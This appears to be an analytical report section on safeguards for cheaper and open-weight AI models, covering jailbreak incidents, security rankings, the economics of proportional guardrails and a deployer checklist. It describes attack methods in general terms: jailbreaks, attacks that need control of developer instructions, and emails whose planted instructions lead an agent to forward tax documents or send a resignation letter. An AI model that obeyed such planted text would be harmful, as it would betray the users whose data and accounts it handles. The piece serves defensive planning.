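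Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix their copies. When Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic could suspend the model and retrain the classifier for everyone. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service and publish a safer version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.

Openly released models come without the safeguards that developers apply when they offer a model as a service. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes two of these, monitoring and access control. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer has neither unless they build them. The report also describes two safeguards in the model itself, filtering the data before training and shaping the model's behaviour afterwards. Both come with the weights, although a skilled user can undo at least the second with further training.

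An open-weight model can be hard to attack. In Ubicloud's comparison, Kimi K2.6 scored 93.77 overall and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 93.55, close to Opus 4.8's 94.95. Ubicloud used small samples for some tests, including only ten scenarios from AgentDojo, so differences of a point or so mean little.

F5 Labs concludes from its scores that security depends on the model rather than the licence, and cites Grok 4.5 as a closed model with weak security. This is right about individual models, but three of the four open-weight lines among F5's ten most capable were in the bottom third for security. GLM-5.2, for example, ranked fourth of 31 on capability and 24th on security.

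### Can a weaker model safely have weaker guardrails?

The argument for matching guardrails to capability is that a less capable model can do less harm, while every filter costs money and blocks some legitimate users. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, a weapons filter on it blocks chemists' legitimate questions without preventing any harm.

The main objection is that attackers can choose their model. As a rough guide, an attacker gains most from the model with the highest value of

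chance of getting past the guardrails × usefulness of the answer

If a flagship model's answers are worth 10 to an attacker on some scale, and the attacker gets past its guardrails 1% of the time, the expected value of an attempt is 0.1. If a cheaper model's answers are worth 6 and the attacker succeeds half the time, the expected value is 3. This attacker would choose the cheaper model, so halving the failure rate of the flagship's guardrails would not stop them.

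The conclusion changes if the task has a minimum requirement. If answers worth less than 8 are useless, the cheaper model doesn't help the attacker, and it makes sense to concentrate guardrails on the flagship. Much of the disagreement about proportional guardrails is therefore about whether a particular kind of harm requires the best model.

Limited ability might keep a model without guardrails from helping to develop new kinds of weapons. Anthropic's experts found that even its best models lacked the original ideas and scientific judgment needed for that work. But limited ability clearly doesn't keep a model from helping with much routine cybercrime. After Amazon's report, Anthropic found that even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the code that had prompted the withdrawal of Fable 5.

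Any minimum requirement also gives only temporary protection, because abilities that once required a flagship model soon appear in cheaper ones. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its weapons classifiers only to Opus 4, as a precaution. Seventeen months later, it judged that its smallest current model needed them too. In cybersecurity, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model, matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A filter on a new closed model's cyber abilities may therefore delay attackers by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but developers shouldn't count on having much longer.

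This makes it important to compare each new model with a fixed level of danger. The system card for Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, says the model didn't advance Anthropic's capability frontier. That is reassuring about new risks, but a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous, as Anthropic acknowledged in its decision on Haiku 5.5.

Scaling guardrails to a model's capability works much worse for prompt injection. The harm from an injection depends on what the agent can reach, and a small model with access to a mailbox can forward the owner's tax documents as well as a large one can. A less capable model may also be easier to deceive. Companies tend to give small models the repetitive work of reading emails and web pages because large ones would cost too much, so the models that read the most planted text may be the least able to resist it.

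A label such as "ASL-3" does not show whether a model resists malicious instructions in its input, because ASL-3 deployment protections address only weapons of mass destruction. A model with excellent weapons filters can still follow an instruction in an email to send a resignation letter.

Proportional guardrails are therefore reasonable for weapons, as long as the developer tests every release against a fixed threshold and treats doubtful cases as dangerous. For injections, the guardrails should depend on what the agent can access, regardless of the model's size.

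### What a deployer has to check and add

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has to check which protections that specific model has, because models from the same developer can differ. Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, for example, differ more in their resistance to prompt injection than many rival products do from each other.

| Type of model | What to check | What to add |
|---|---|---|
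| Cheaper model from a developer with strong safeguards | Which classifiers cover this exact version, and how it resists injections in the same kind of work | Limits on tools, and checks on tool calls |
| Model from a developer with weak or undisclosed safeguards | Independent jailbreak tests of the current version | Checks on prompts and responses, as well as the measures above |
| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | Whether published safety scores came from the model alone or from a hosted service | All of these, plus logs and monitoring for abuse |

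System cards answer some of these questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, covers prompt injection and multi-turn jailbreaks for two models outside the flagship line. But a refusal rate in a system card may have been measured on the model alone when the customer uses it with filters, or the reverse. A deployer should ask the supplier directly, particularly when buying the model through another company's cloud.

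Deployers can block some attacks at almost no expense by letting users write only their own messages. Two of FAR.AI's three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed control over the developer's instructions, and one of those also needed control over the start of the response. This restriction wouldn't have stopped the third, a public jailbreak, so the deployer would still need a filter.

A company that runs an open-weight model itself can read the model's activations, so it could train its own probe and use a larger guard model only for suspicious cases. For a company without the staff to do this, an existing guard model is more realistic. Even if the guard adds a large percentage to the cost of a cheap model, the sum may be small. At the prices above, checking a million tokens would cost 50 cents.

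These additions protect the deployer's own service and customers. They don't stop a criminal from downloading the same weights and running them without a filter. Only the developer could have made that harder, before releasing the weights.

The deployer should test the whole product with its guardrails on, using attacks suited to the job, and repeat the tests whenever the model, its version or its reasoning setting changes. If the product sends flagged requests to a second model, as Fable 5 does, that model needs the same tests.
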